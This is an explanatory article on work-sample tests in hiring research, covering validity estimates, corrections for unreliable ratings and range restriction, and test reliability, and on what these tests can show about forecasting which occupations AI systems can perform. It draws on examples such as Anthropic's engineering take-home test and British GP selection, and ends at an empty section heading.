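# Work-Sample Tests as a Basis for Forecasting Which Occupations AI Can Perform

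## What a work-sample test is and what it is asked to forecast

In a work-sample test, a job candidate performs tasks that come from the job, or closely resemble it, and an assessor grades the result. For example, a welder might weld a joint, and an applicant for an office job might transcribe a memo. Employers have used such tests for decades to decide whom to hire, and psychologists have studied how well the scores predict performance at work. AI researchers now give AI systems the same kind of test, often hoping to learn which occupations AI could take on.

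Both kinds of candidate have taken a take-home exercise that the AI company Anthropic has used since early 2024 to test applicants for performance engineering, the job of making code run faster on specialised chips. Tristan Hume describes the test's history in *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* (January 2026). Applicants receive a simulated chip and a slow program, and rewrite the program to finish in as few clock cycles as they can. They had four hours at first and two hours later, and could use AI tools. More than 1,000 people completed the test, and dozens of them now work at Anthropic.

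Hume, who designed the exercise, also ran the company's own Claude models on it. Claude Opus 4 beat almost every human applicant within the four-hour limit. Its successor, Opus 4.5, reached the pass mark of the two-hour version in under an hour. By the end of the two hours, it had matched the best human result for that time limit, which came from a person who had relied heavily on an earlier Claude model. The best human solution with unlimited time was still ahead in January 2026.

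A human applicant with that two-hour score would have been an obvious hire. It is harder to say whether the same score means that Claude could do a performance engineer's job, and the answer depends on how the test relates to the job.

### How such a test is built

Building a work-sample test starts with a job analysis, which identifies the job's duties, how much each one matters, and the skills and tools they require. The U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board's *Job Simulations* (2009), a study of federal hiring, gives a full example from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). The IRS needed people to answer taxpayers' questions by telephone. Through a job analysis and talks with managers and experts in the work, it identified seven competencies to assess and chose taking calls as the task for assessing them.

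A badly chosen task can miss most of a job. In the Board's example, an applicant for a clerical job who types a memo has not shown any ability to deal with customers. A test can also become outdated as the job changes. *Work Samples and Simulations*, guidance from the federal Office of Personnel Management (OPM), mentions a test of drafting on a typewriter that is still used after the office has stopped using typewriters.

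Next the designer fixes the conditions so that all candidates take the same test. At the IRS, an applicant sits at a desk with a telephone, spends 30 minutes on an information packet, and then takes four calls of five to seven minutes each from an assessor who plays a taxpayer. The first call is practice. Fidelity is how closely a test reproduces the tasks, materials, tools and conditions of the job. A test with a real telephone and a live caller has high fidelity, while one that describes an angry caller in writing and offers four replies to choose from has low fidelity. Designers give up some fidelity for convenience. Hume initially gave candidates four hours because engineers rarely face deadlines of less than an hour, then cut this to two because the longer test was delaying hiring by weeks.

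The scoring standard can apply to the process, the product or both. The IRS assessor scores the process, comparing what the applicant does on the call with written benchmarks for each competency. Hume's test scores only the product, by counting clock cycles. Product scoring of this kind is quick and hard to dispute, but it covers only what the scorer thought to check. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) audited 25 public tasks from APEX-SWE, a set of software engineering trials for AI. In 13 of them, a system could alter the source data and still pass every test. One task called for uploading a file of user records. Six tests checked that the script ran and that a non-empty file arrived in the right place, but none compared the records with the originals.

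The last step is to check scores against a criterion, the outcome the test is meant to predict. Training grades and supervisors' ratings are common choices, according to the National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991). An employer can test current staff and compare their scores with their ratings, or test applicants and wait to see how they do. The results are usually summarized by the validity coefficient, which is the correlation between test scores and the criterion among the people tested. A coefficient of 0 means there is no linear relationship, and 1 means there is a perfect one. The Merit Systems Protection Board calls .30 or more desirable for a hiring test, and the averages it cites for work samples range from .33 to .54.

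Many employers skip this step. Most of the federal organisations that told the Board they used job simulations believed the simulations had improved their hiring, but few had measured the effect. The IRS did run a validation study and found a strong relationship between scores and success on the job. Hume's evidence is weaker, consisting of anecdotes about people who did well on the test. An early applicant who scored far above everyone else later found a way around a compiler bug that was blocking a launch, and several strong engineers were hired straight from university on the strength of their scores. These anecdotes don't show how low scorers would have performed, since most of them were presumably never hired.

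Without a criterion study, the evidence for a test is experts' judgment that its content represents the work. This is real evidence and easier to get, but it doesn't show whether scores predict performance. The same gap exists in AI research. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), a critique of how researchers evaluate AI agents, distinguishes whether an evaluation covers the full range of what it claims to measure from whether its score predicts performance in deployment. Both are questions of validity, the degree to which evidence supports a given conclusion from a score, so a test can be valid for one conclusion but not another.

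### Signs and samples

The classic argument for using work samples instead of cheaper general aptitude tests comes from the psychologists Wernimont and Campbell (1968). Smith (1991), in *Work Samples as Measures of Performance*, quotes their complaint that selection had come to treat tests as "signs, or indicators of predispositions to behave in certain ways". An aptitude score is a sign because it reflects a trait that a theory connects to the job, whereas a work sample is a piece of the job behaviour itself. Wernimont and Campbell held that the best predictor of future performance is past performance. They advised employers to look first for examples of the required behaviour in an applicant's work history, and to use a simulation if there were none.

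Work samples should predict job performance better than written tests because they require fewer assumptions. It takes fewer assumptions to predict whether someone can repair a gearbox from their repair of another gearbox than from their vocabulary score. In a 1972 study by the psychologist Campion, which Smith describes, maintenance mechanics at a food company installed pulleys and belts, repaired a gearbox, aligned a motor and fitted a bushing into a sprocket. They also took several written tests, including one of mechanical comprehension. Scores on the practical tasks correlated with supervisors' ratings of the mechanics' tool use, accuracy and overall ability, but none of the written tests had a statistically significant correlation with any of the three ratings.

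Resemblance may not be the whole explanation, and Smith lists several others from the same literature. A complex task may draw on abilities in combination, whereas separate aptitude tests only add them up. It may also bring out a person's working habits. Applicants may try harder at something that looks like the job. Or the test may simply pick out people who have done the work before, and so reflect experience more than talent. University admissions offer a similar puzzle. In *Admission testing for higher education*, Niessen, Meijer and Tendeiro (2018) studied applicants to a Dutch psychology programme who read two chapters of a first-year textbook and sat an exam on them. In most comparisons, the exam predicted later grades about as well as school grades did. But in a follow-up study of psychology students, such scores had no relationship with cognitive ability, contrary to what the researchers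 expected.

The experience explanation matters most once the candidate is an AI model. When Opus 4.5 caught up with the applicants, Hume built a replacement test from a tricky optimisation he had once done at work, and Claude solved that too. Hume thought this was because engineers on many platforms have struggled with the same problem, so the training data held plenty about it. He then switched to puzzles in a tiny, odd instruction set that resembles nothing in the job. Claude failed these, while people could still do well. The final version is closer to an aptitude test than to a work sample, and Hume says he was sad to give up the realism.

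In practice, many tests fall between the two poles. Lievens and Sackett (2017), in *The Effects of Predictor Method Factors on Selection Outcomes*, describe tests by their degree of realistic context. Even a little context can help. Personality questionnaires whose items include words such as "at work" have an average validity of .24, compared with .11 for those without such words.

### Three inferences from one score

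People use work-sample scores to draw three sorts of conclusion, and evidence for one of them is easily mistaken for evidence for another.

An employer with one vacancy wants to rank the candidates and hire the top one, so only their order matters.

A licensing body, or a firm deciding whether to let an AI system do its accounts, wants to know whether a particular candidate meets the job's standard. Ranking the candidates doesn't answer that question, because the best of a weak field may still be inadequate. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) points out that rank among AI models is also a very unstable measure, because the population of models changes so fast.

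A forecaster of automation has a fixed candidate, one AI system or one generation of systems, and wants to sort occupations by whether it can do them.

The validity coefficients in hiring research measure only how well a test ranks candidates. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose three AI systems each take a work trial in three occupations and then do the real job for a month. In each cell of the table, the first figure is the percentage of trial tasks passed, and the second is the percentage of the month's work that the employer accepts without redoing it.

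| Occupation | System A (trial / job) | System B (trial / job) | System C (trial / job) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeper | 60 / 10 | 75 / 25 | 90 / 40 |
| Paralegal | 40 / 30 | 55 / 45 | 70 / 60 |
| Customer service representative | 20 / 50 | 35 / 65 | 50 / 80 |

In the bookkeepers' row, the systems' job performance rises in exact proportion to their trial scores, so the validity coefficient is 1. It is also 1 for paralegals and customer service, a level no hiring test has ever reached.

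In System A's column, the trials rank bookkeeping first and customer service last, but the job results rank the occupations in the opposite order. The correlation between trial and job results across occupations is −1 for Systems A, B and C. A forecaster who relied on these trials would get the order of automation backwards, even though each trial has a perfect validity coefficient.

In every cell, the job result equals the trial score plus a constant for the occupation: −50 for bookkeeping, −10 for paralegal work, and +30 for customer service. Computing a correlation within one occupation involves subtracting that occupation's average from each figure, which removes the constant, so its size does not affect the coefficient. Comparing occupations, however, requires knowing the constant.

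The relation between trial scores and real work in each job also determines which systems meet a standard. If an employer needs 60% of the work to be acceptable, System C fails as a bookkeeper with a trial score of 90, while System B qualifies in customer service with a score of 35. Setting a pass mark for a job therefore requires a record of how trial scores correspond to the level of real work in that job.

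Constants this large are an exaggeration, but smaller ones could easily arise. The bookkeeping trial might supply a complete set of receipts, when much of the real job is chasing the missing ones. The customer service trial might include only the most difficult calls. To measure the constants, someone would have to give the same system trials in many occupations and compare its scores with its results in the actual jobs, which an employer filling a post has no reason to do.

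The published coefficients describe how scores and performance vary together among people, so using them even to rank AI systems against each other assumes that the same relationship holds among those systems. Even for people, the coefficients may be revised. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, repeats a warning from the hiring literature against treating inherited coefficients as fixed constants. The warning arose from recent corrections to the meta-analyses, or pooled studies, from which such coefficients come.

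### From tasks to occupations to workers

Forecasters mainly use three kinds of evidence to judge which occupations AI can perform. An exposure index scores how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up, usually from ratings of task descriptions by people or AI models. The descriptions often come from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and their tasks and activities. A general benchmark scores AI models on a standard set of questions or problems that test knowledge, reasoning or coding but are not sampled from any job. A work trial gives an AI system a realistic job task and grades the output. The number of work trials has grown. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey, sorts 79 benchmarks, including GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, by the kind of work they cover. Those two grade AI output against professionals' work.

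In Wernimont and Campbell's terms, a general benchmark is a sign and a work trial is a sample. An exposure index is neither, because it is made without having a candidate perform any task.

All three start from tasks or abilities, but an occupation combines many tasks with different standards of competence. Hua and colleagues point out that a benchmark may be named after a whole profession even if it samples only a small fraction of the work. The standard for a task can also depend on the job it is part of. Compiling a table of figures from a stack of reports, for example, has to meet one standard as the last step of an analysis and another as a check during an audit.

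An AI can match people at one task in an occupation while people still do other parts of the job. By January 2026, Claude could match the best applicants for Anthropic's engineering jobs at two hours of optimising code. Hume reported that the company's engineers still had plenty to do, but their work had shifted towards hard debugging, designing systems, finding ways to verify that those systems were correct, and simplifying Claude's code. He added that these skills are difficult to test objectively without a lot of time or shared context. A work sample was therefore least likely to include the parts of the job that people still did.

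AI can replace workers before or after it becomes able to perform their whole occupation. If an AI system takes over half the work of ten clerks and the volume of work stays the same, five clerks can handle the rest, even though the system cannot do a clerk's whole job. If the lower cost doubles the volume of work, all ten stay. A system that could do the whole job might still replace nobody if it costs more than the staff or if the law requires a person to sign.

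## How well work samples predict job performance in people

For about twenty years, the standard estimate of how well work samples predict job performance was a validity coefficient of .54. The best current estimate is .33. The estimate fell because researchers re-examined the old studies and found that many of them should not have been counted. Both figures are still used, and the U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board gave them in 2009 as the two ends of its range.

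### How the estimate fell

The .54 goes back to a 1974 review of more than 60 studies by the psychologists Asher and Sciarrino. They divided work samples into motor tests, such as operating a sewing machine or tracing an electrical circuit, and verbal tests, such as writing business letters or role-playing a telephone call to a customer. Smith reports that 43% of the motor tests' coefficients for job proficiency exceeded .50, compared with 21% for the verbal tests. Only biographical information about applicants did better than the motor tests. Verbal tests predicted success in training better, with 39% of their coefficients above .50, compared with 29% for motor tests.

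Hunter and Hunter's 1984 meta-analysis drew on this literature and found an average correlation of .54 between work-sample scores and job performance. *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (Schmidt and Hunter, 1998) repeated the figure in a table of 19 hiring methods that became the field's standard reference. Work samples ranked first, just ahead of tests of general cognitive ability and structured interviews, both at .51.

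*A meta-analysis of work sample test validity* (Roth, Bobko and McFarland, 2005) found serious faults in the 1974 review. The review had counted as work samples both written tests of job knowledge and situational judgement tests, which describe a problem at work and ask what to do about it. Some of its studies had compared only the best and worst thirds of the people tested, which inflates a correlation because it leaves out the people who are hardest to tell apart. In other studies, the person who judged job performance had also run the work-sample test or knew the scores. Six coefficients with this last fault had a pooled average of .69. Hunter and Hunter had not published a list of the studies behind their .54, so nobody could remove the flawed ones and recalculate it.

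The new meta-analysis used stricter rules, including only studies in which candidates performed tasks, rather than saying how they would perform them, and different people rated the test and the job. That left 54 studies of 10,469 people. The average observed correlation between test scores and job performance was .26, which became .33 after a correction for unreliable measures of job performance. Even among these studies, the average observed correlation was higher in those published up to 1982 (.31) than in later ones (.25). Roth and colleagues found that the correlation differed little between military and civilian jobs, and showed no clear trend as jobs became more complex, on a scale that ran from unskilled work to scientific research.

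### Correcting for unreliable ratings

Most of these studies measure job performance by supervisors' ratings, and two supervisors who rate the same worker often disagree. The correlation between their ratings measures reliability, and published averages are around .52 to .60, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Random error in the ratings lowers their correlation with any test, even one that predicts true performance well.

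To estimate what the correlation would be with error-free ratings, researchers divide the observed correlation by the square root of the reliability:

corrected validity = .26 / √.60 = .26 / .775 = .34

The published figure is .33 because some of the 54 studies used objective measures of performance, such as output. Roth and his co-authors assumed a reliability of .80 for those measures, so they made a smaller correction. With a reliability of .52 for every study, the figure would be .36.

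The correction is reasonable for someone who wants to know about performance itself rather than one supervisor's opinion of it, but it estimates something nobody has observed. An employer who compared test scores with actual ratings should expect a correlation of about .26. Schoen (2023), in *Hocus-pocus and hydraulics functions*, goes further and calls using corrected validities for selection a dubious practice.

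### Correcting for range restriction

Researchers can compare test scores with job performance only for people who got the job. If the employer used the test to choose them, the low scorers are missing and the remaining scores are bunched together. This is range restriction, and it lowers the observed correlation. The standard correction uses U, the standard deviation of scores among applicants divided by the standard deviation among those hired. If r is the validity after the correction for unreliable ratings, then:

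corrected validity = U × r / √(1 + (U² − 1) × r²)

If an employer hires the top-scoring half of applicants on the test alone, the standard deviation of scores among those hired is only .60 of what it was among applicants, so U is 1.67. With an r of .33, the formula then gives a validity of .50. This one optional correction could therefore reverse most of the drop in the estimated validity of work samples.

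Roth and his co-authors did not correct for range restriction, the narrowing of scores that results from testing only people who were hired. Neither did Sackett, Zhang and colleagues when they revised the whole 1998 table in 2022, in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*. In 53 of the 54 work-sample studies, researchers had given the test to current employees (a concurrent design). Those employees had almost certainly been hired through some other process, such as an interview, which would narrow their work-sample scores only to the extent that it selected the same people the test would have.

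Sackett and colleagues calculated how much the range of work-sample scores narrows when employers hire using another method. The highest correlations they could find between hiring methods were around .50. If an employer hires the top 30% of applicants on a method that correlates .50 with the work sample, the standard deviation of work-sample scores among those hired falls only from 1 to about .90. Even when they assumed that employers hired just the top 5%, correcting for this narrowing raised their validity estimates by at most .04.

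Earlier meta-analysts had often measured range restriction in the few studies that tested applicants, where it can be severe, and then applied the same correction to the concurrent studies, which were usually far more numerous. Removing such corrections lowered the estimates for several methods. The table below compares the old and new estimates. The last column, from *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), gives the value that validity should exceed in about nine settings out of ten.

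| Hiring method | Schmidt and Hunter | Sackett and colleagues | About 90% of settings exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview (same job-related questions for everyone, with fixed scoring) | .51 | .42 | .18 |
| Job knowledge test | .48 | .40 | .23 |
| Work sample | .54 | .33 | .21 |
| Cognitive ability test | .51 | .31 | .13 |
| Assessment centre (a series of simulated work exercises) | .37 | .29 | .17 |
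| Situational judgement test | not listed | .26 | .11 to .13 |
| Unstructured interview | .38 | .19 | −.01 |

The estimates for work samples and ability tests fell by almost the same amount, but for different reasons. The estimate for ability tests fell mainly because Sackett and his co-authors rejected a large correction for range restriction. The old estimate of .54 for work samples never included such a correction, because Hunter and Hunter lacked the data. It fell because better studies replaced the old ones. Of the two nearly equal estimates from 1998, only the one for ability tests included the correction.

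By 2023, Sackett and colleagues were already listing updated estimates of .23 for cognitive ability and .33 for assessment centres, the same as for work samples. Structured interviews have the highest average but vary widely between settings, so their value in the last column is lower than that for work samples.

### The dispute over the new figures

Philip Roth, who led the 2005 meta-analysis, is among the critics of the 2022 revision. In *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, Oh, Le and Roth (2023) argue that range restriction in concurrent studies may be much worse than Sackett's group assumes. They say that the basis on which employers originally hired people could plausibly correlate as highly as .90 with the test under study, and that hiring 30% of applicants or fewer is not extreme. They also argue that the correction method Sackett's group chose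 understates the problem.

Oh, Mendoza and Le (2023), in *To correct or not to correct for range restriction*, object that a lack of data on restriction is not evidence that there was none. They also cite older meta-analyses in which studies of applicants and studies of current employees produced similar observed coefficients. If restriction were much more severe among the applicants, their coefficients should have been lower. Where data are missing, they propose taking the spread of scores among applicants nationally and reducing it somewhat, because the people who apply for any one job are more alike. An earlier study that Sackett co-wrote found that the reduction should be about 10% for ability tests.

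In their reply, *Correcting for range restriction in meta-analysis*, Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2023) favour making the correction whenever researchers have the necessary information. Meta-analysts usually don't, because the original studies rarely report how the employees got their jobs. Sackett and his colleagues accept that the conditions Oh and his co-authors describe would cause substantial restriction, but consider them uncommon. Without those conditions, leaving out the correction produces a modest underestimate.

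Sackett's position looks stronger for work samples. A correlation near .90 would require employers to have hired people using something very similar to the work sample later used in the study, and it is hard to believe that this happened in most of the 53 concurrent studies. The true average is probably a little above .33, and the dispute gives no reason to reinstate the studies behind the .54 estimate.

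How work samples rank against ability tests is less certain. Oh and colleagues report that the standard deviation of ability scores among employees is typically about .70 times that among applicants, while the ratio for personality tests is above .90. If .70 is right, the formula above raises the validity of ability tests from .31 to about .42. The validity of work samples might rise too, but nobody has the data to estimate by how much.

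Sackett's group reports that many practitioners were relieved by the lower figures, because they could never match the old ones in their own companies. Their experience only weakly supports the lower figures, since range restriction may have reduced the companies' results too. OPM's federal hiring guidance still describes performance on work samples as relating "highly" to performance on the job.

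### What a coefficient of .33 means

Suppose an employer tests two applicants, chosen at random, and hires the one with the higher score. If scores and job performance are normally distributed, the chance that this person is also the better performer is:

0.5 + arcsin(.33) / π = 0.5 + .336 / 3.142 = .61

The employer would be right 61% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The figure would be 68% with the old coefficient of .54 and 64% with the coefficient of .42 for structured interviews.

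Predictions for individuals are also imprecise. An applicant who scores one standard deviation above average, higher than 84% of applicants, is predicted to perform a third of a standard deviation above average. But individuals vary so much around that prediction that about 36% of applicants with this score would be below-average performers. Test scores account for 11% of the variance in performance (.33 squared).

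A test this weak can still be worth a lot to an employer who hires many people. Schmidt and Hunter calculate the gain in output per hire by multiplying the test's validity by the standard deviation of output among workers and by the average standardized score of those hired. In skilled jobs, the standard deviation is about 32% of the average worker's output. If an employer hires the top half of applicants, their average score is 0.80, so the gain over hiring at random is .33 × 32% × 0.80, or about 8%. With a validity of .54, the gain would have been about 14%. Errors are just as common as when someone judges a single candidate, but they partly cancel out over hundreds of hires.

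### Work samples and cognitive ability

Work-sample scores correlate only moderately with cognitive ability, so they are unlikely to predict performance simply because clever people do well at most tests and most jobs. Schmidt and Hunter put the correlation at .38. Roth and colleagues found .32 but thought range restriction had lowered it, and military studies that corrected for this suggested .48. Even at .48, ability would account for less than a quarter of the variance in work-sample scores.

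What a work sample adds to an ability test, its incremental validity, depends on this overlap. If r₁ and r₂ are the validities of the two tests and r₁₂ is the correlation between them, the validity of the best weighted combination is:

R = √[(r₁² + r₂² − 2 × r₁ × r₂ × r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²)]

With the 1998 values (.51 for the ability test, .54 for the work sample and .38 for the correlation between them), the combined validity, R, is .63. Adding a work sample to an ability test thus appeared to raise validity by .12, or 24%. With the revised validities of .31 and .33 and the same correlation, R is only .39, a gain of about .08. Roth's group calculated a gain of .06 from their own data, without correcting either test for range restriction. The work sample now adds less in absolute terms, but the ability test's validity is also much lower, so the proportional gain is about as large as before.

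Experience may account for some of the rest of the score, as Asher and Sciarrino suggested. Schmidt and Hunter note that employers can use these tests only with applicants who already know the job, so some experience or training is a precondition. Beyond that point, the amount of experience hardly matters. Relevant experience before hiring has a validity of just .07 in the 2022 revision, so a test that measured only experience could not reach .33. The work sample must also measure how much people learned from their experience, or skills they acquired some other way.

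### Why a piece of the job predicts no better

Wernimont and Campbell's argument for samples over signs suggests that work samples should have the highest validity in the table. Sackett and his co-authors do see support for the argument in their results, because the methods with the highest validity are all specific to the job. Results for job knowledge tests also support it. Their average observed validity was .22 across all 164 studies in one meta-analysis, but .31 in the 59 studies whose tests matched the job.

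A test can be relevant to a job without closely resembling the work. Structured interviews and written knowledge tests resemble the work much less than hands-on trials do, yet they have higher average validities. This comparison is rough because the studies covered different jobs and people, but it gives no sign that realism improves prediction once a test is about the right job. *The Predictive Validity of a Work Sample*, a 1977 laboratory experiment, found that a work sample predicted performance about as well as two paper-and-pencil tests did.

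Noisy ratings, the usual explanation for low validity, account for only part of the gap. The correction for disagreement between supervisors has already raised the coefficient from .26 to .33, but it can't remove errors that supervisors share. If two supervisors overrate a likeable employee, their agreement counts as reliability.

Ratings also cover more than skill at the tasks in the test. A supervisor may consider whether a mechanic turns up on time, helps colleagues or keeps customers happy, none of which can be measured by a test on a gearbox. Correlations are much higher when researchers replace the ratings with a second work sample. In a 1982 review that Smith describes, Robertson and Kandola found a median correlation of .49 when both the test and the criterion were manual tasks, and .75 when decision-making tests were used to predict performance in an assessment centre. They warned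 against treating these figures as measures of validity. Two similar tests may correlate highly because they measure the same thing, even if it isn't known how either relates to the job.

Roth's group found that work samples predict objective measures, such as output, about as well as they predict ratings, with average observed correlations within .01 of each other. This suggests that the breadth of ratings is not the main problem. Objective measures also have faults, though, since output may depend on the equipment or the supply of work as well as on the worker.

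In a 1971 study of sewing machine operators, also in Smith's review, work-sample tests failed to predict earnings. Inskeep gave the operators three tests that closely copied shirt-making operations: aligning pieces of cloth in clips, threading needles, and sewing along a pattern on a slowed-down production machine. He compared their times with their piece-rate earnings, which depended directly on how much they produced. The correlations were −.02, −.06 and −.08, none statistically significant, when they should have been strongly negative because faster operators would earn more. Inskeep offered no explanation, and Smith suspected that earnings were a poor measure of performance.

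The tests may also have covered too little of the job, a risk the National Research Council notes for hands-on measures. Each of Inskeep's tests measured one operation for a few minutes, while earnings built up over whole shifts. A short test tends to show what people can do when they know someone is watching, which may differ from what they do day to day.

These studies may understate how well work samples predict job performance, because they mostly tested current employees. Those employees had already been hired, trained and kept on for at least some time, so most people who could not do the work at all were gone. A test that easily separates trained welders from untrained ones may be little help in judging which of two trained welders is better, and almost all the evidence is about comparisons between people who can already do the job. The evidence is also more about current performance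 than future performance, because a concurrent study compares test scores with performance at about the same time. Only one of Roth's 54 studies tested applicants and then measured how they later performed.

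## How work samples mislead about people

Work samples predict job performance only moderately well, partly because of faults in how employers build and run them. Psychologists have studied many of these faults separately, so the effect of each can be roughly estimated. Some make candidates look better than they will be at work, while others make it harder to tell candidates apart.

### When realism helps

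A written imitation of a job can predict performance about as well as a hands-on test, even though realism is the main attraction of a work sample. In 1990, the psychologists Motowidlo, Dunnette and Carter built what they called a low-fidelity simulation for choosing managers in the telecommunications industry. Applicants read descriptions of work situations and, from a list of five responses to each, picked the ones they would be most and least likely to make. Among about 120 serving managers, scores correlated between .28 and .37 with supervisors' ratings. Motowidlo and Tippins (1993), in *Further studies of the low-fidelity simulation*, found a somewhat lower average correlation of .25.

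The selection of family doctors in Britain allows a more direct comparison, because the same applicants took tests at several levels of realism. Until the COVID-19 pandemic, applicants for training in general practice sat a written test of clinical knowledge and a situational judgement test. Many then went to a selection centre, a kind of assessment centre, where they consulted with actors playing patients. Lievens and Patterson (2011), in *The validity and incremental validity of knowledge tests, low-fidelity simulations*, followed 196 applicants into the job. All three methods predicted job performance. The judgement test improved on the prediction from the knowledge test, and the selection centre improved on the prediction from the judgement test.

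A much larger study makes the live simulations look less useful. Tiffin, Morley and colleagues (2024), in *New evidence on the validity of the selection methods for recruitment*, used records of more than 31,000 applicants from 2015 to 2021 to predict marks in a clinical skills exam that trainees must pass. When the researchers used all three scores together, a rise of one standard deviation on the judgement test went with a rise of .34 standard deviations in the exam mark, compared with .28 for the knowledge test and .18 for the selection centre. The selection centre explained about 4% of the variance in exam marks beyond what the written tests explained. Only about 5,550 applicants had sat the exam, so the researchers estimated the missing marks statistically, but the actual marks alone gave similar results.

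The selection centre predicted exam results least well, even though both it and the exam use simulated consultations. Taken alone, it correlated .39 with the exam, compared with .51 for the knowledge test and .56 for the judgement test. One likely reason is unreliability. Earlier research had found that scores on alternative versions of the selection centre correlated only about .50 with each other. Correcting for this raises its correlation with the exam from .39 to about .55. The written tests have reliabilities of about .85, so the same correction raises their correlations only to .55 and .61. On these figures, realism made little difference, and the selection centre's main weakness was that it sampled too little of each doctor's behaviour.

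The selection centre did better relative to the written tests among weak candidates. In the quarter of applicants with the lowest combined written scores, its coefficient was .21, the same as the judgement test's, while the knowledge test's was .15. Some of this is an artefact, because Tiffin and colleagues chose the group by its written scores, which narrowed the range of those scores and lowered the written tests' coefficients. But a narrower range should not change how many exam marks go with each extra point on a test. That number also fell by about a third for the knowledge test and a quarter for the judgement test, while the selection centre's hardly changed. The researchers suggest that live simulations may be worth bringing back for borderline applicants only.

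Realism seems to help most when it adds behaviour that matters for the criterion but that a written test leaves out. Tiffin's group cites a study of psychiatry training in which the selection centre predicted the later clinical exam better than the general practice selection centre did, perhaps because it resembled that exam more closely. *Assessment centers vs situational judgment tests* compared an assessment centre with a video judgement test for managers at a large utility company. The two appeared to measure different things, and both predicted salary over the next six years.

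Realistic exercises also take more testing time. *Evaluating cognitive ability, knowledge tests and situational judgement tests for postgraduate selection* (Koczwara, Patterson and colleagues, 2012) describes an earlier version of the doctors' selection process, in which 90 minutes was enough for either 50 questions on the judgement test or three exercises at the selection centre.

### How many tasks a stable score needs

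A candidate's score depends on the candidate, but also on which tasks the test happens to include and who grades them. Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and his colleagues developed, splits the variance in scores among these sources. If every candidate performs the same tasks and the same raters grade all of them, then:

reliability = P / (P + PT/t + PR/r + E/(t × r))

P is the variance from differences between people that hold across tasks and raters. PT is the variance from different people being better at different tasks, and PR is the variance from raters favouring different people. E is the remaining variance, t is the number of tasks and r is the number of raters. Adding tasks shrinks PT's contribution but adding raters does not, so it matters which source of variance is larger.

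The US armed forces produced some of the best evidence on how work samples mislead in the 1980s, in the Job Performance Measurement Project, which led to the National Research Council's study of performance assessment. Enlisted personnel carried out tasks from their jobs while examiners scored each step. Richard Shavelson and his colleagues applied generalizability theory to the results for jobs such as Marine rifleman and Navy machinist's mate. Examiners who watched the same performance agreed closely, so adding a second examiner did little to improve reliability. But the people who did best on one task often didn't do best on another.

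Smith describes a similar result from a 1977 study by Schmidt and colleagues, in which apprentices in the metal trades made a workpiece. Two raters' scores correlated .95 for how closely the work kept to the specified dimensions and .89 for its finish. But the scores' internal consistency, or how well the parts of the test agreed with one another, was only .50 for dimensions and .59 for finish. An employer who checked only whether the raters agreed would have greatly overestimated the test's reliability.

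We can use the doctors' selection centre to work out how many tasks are enough. Koczwara's group had scores for 188 applicants on a group discussion, a consultation with an actor and a written exercise in setting priorities. The correlations between pairs of exercises were .30, .28 and .20, an average of .26. About 26% of the variance in an exercise's scores therefore came from differences between applicants that carried over to the other exercises. Each exercise had a reliability of about .90 on its own, so random inconsistency accounted for only about 10%. The remaining 64% reflected how a particular applicant did on a particular exercise in front of a particular assessor.

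With an average correlation of .26, the reliability of a test with n exercises is:

reliability = n × .26 / (1 + (n − 1) × .26)

The table assumes 30 minutes for each exercise, as in the actual selection centre.

| Exercises | Testing time | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 minutes | .26 |
| 3 | 1.5 hours | .51 |
| 6 | 3 hours | .68 |
| 12 | 6 hours | .81 |
| 26 | 13 hours | .90 |

A reliability of .80 is a common minimum for decisions about individuals, and reaching it would take most of a working day. These estimates are probably a little pessimistic because the applicants had already passed the written tests, which restricted the range of scores.

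Koczwara and colleagues list a reliability of .87 for the selection centre's overall score, well above the .51 in the table. Assessors gave each applicant four ratings in each of three exercises, and the usual formula produces about .87 if it treats all 12 ratings as separate observations. That figure measures how consistent the ratings were on those three exercises. The .51 estimates how well the scores would agree with scores on three different exercises, and it is close to the .50 that earlier researchers found when they compared alternative versions of the selection centre.

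### What the ratings measure

The assessors at the selection centre rated the same competencies in each exercise: empathy, communication, coping with pressure, and problem solving and professional integrity. If these are lasting traits, an applicant who shows empathy with the patient should also tend to show it in the group discussion.

The reliability of .90 within an exercise implies that ratings of different competencies in the same exercise correlated about .7 on average. The correlation of .26 between exercises implies that two ratings from different exercises correlated only about .2. The ratings therefore depended much more on the exercise than on any trait that carried over between exercises. Psychologists call this pattern the exercise effect and have known of it in assessment centres since at least 1982, when Sackett and Dreher found it in ratings of managers.

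One explanation is that an assessor who watches an applicant for half an hour forms a general impression, which affects all four ratings. Another is that the ratings are accurate and people behave differently in different situations. A doctor might be patient with a worried stranger but short with a talkative colleague. We can't tell these explanations apart from the British data, because each exercise had a different assessor.

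If general impressions are to blame, better scoring should help. But if behaviour really varies, the score for each exercise may be sound, but its label is wrong. A high rating for empathy then describes how the applicant treated one patient, and an employer should not expect it to hold for the rest of the job.

The written judgement test, which covered 50 situations, correlated .40 with the simulated consultation and .39 with the group discussion. The two exercises correlated only .28 with each other. The written test therefore predicted performance in each exercise better than the other exercise did, presumably because it sampled many more situations.

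Ratings can also reflect things unrelated to the work. In a 1974 laboratory study that Smith reviews, Hamner and colleagues had students act as managers and rate people stocking a grocery shelf. The good performers shelved 48 cans in three minutes and the poor ones shelved 24. The raters could have counted the cans, but performance accounted for only 30% of the variance in ratings, while the race and sex of the people involved accounted for 23%.

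More specific scoring can prevent some rater bias. In a 1979 study by Brugnoli and colleagues, 56 white maintenance mechanics watched videotapes of a black applicant and a white applicant. The researchers found racial bias only when the mechanics gave overall ratings of a task irrelevant to the job, and it disappeared when the mechanics first filled in a detailed record of what the applicant had done.

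### Working under observation

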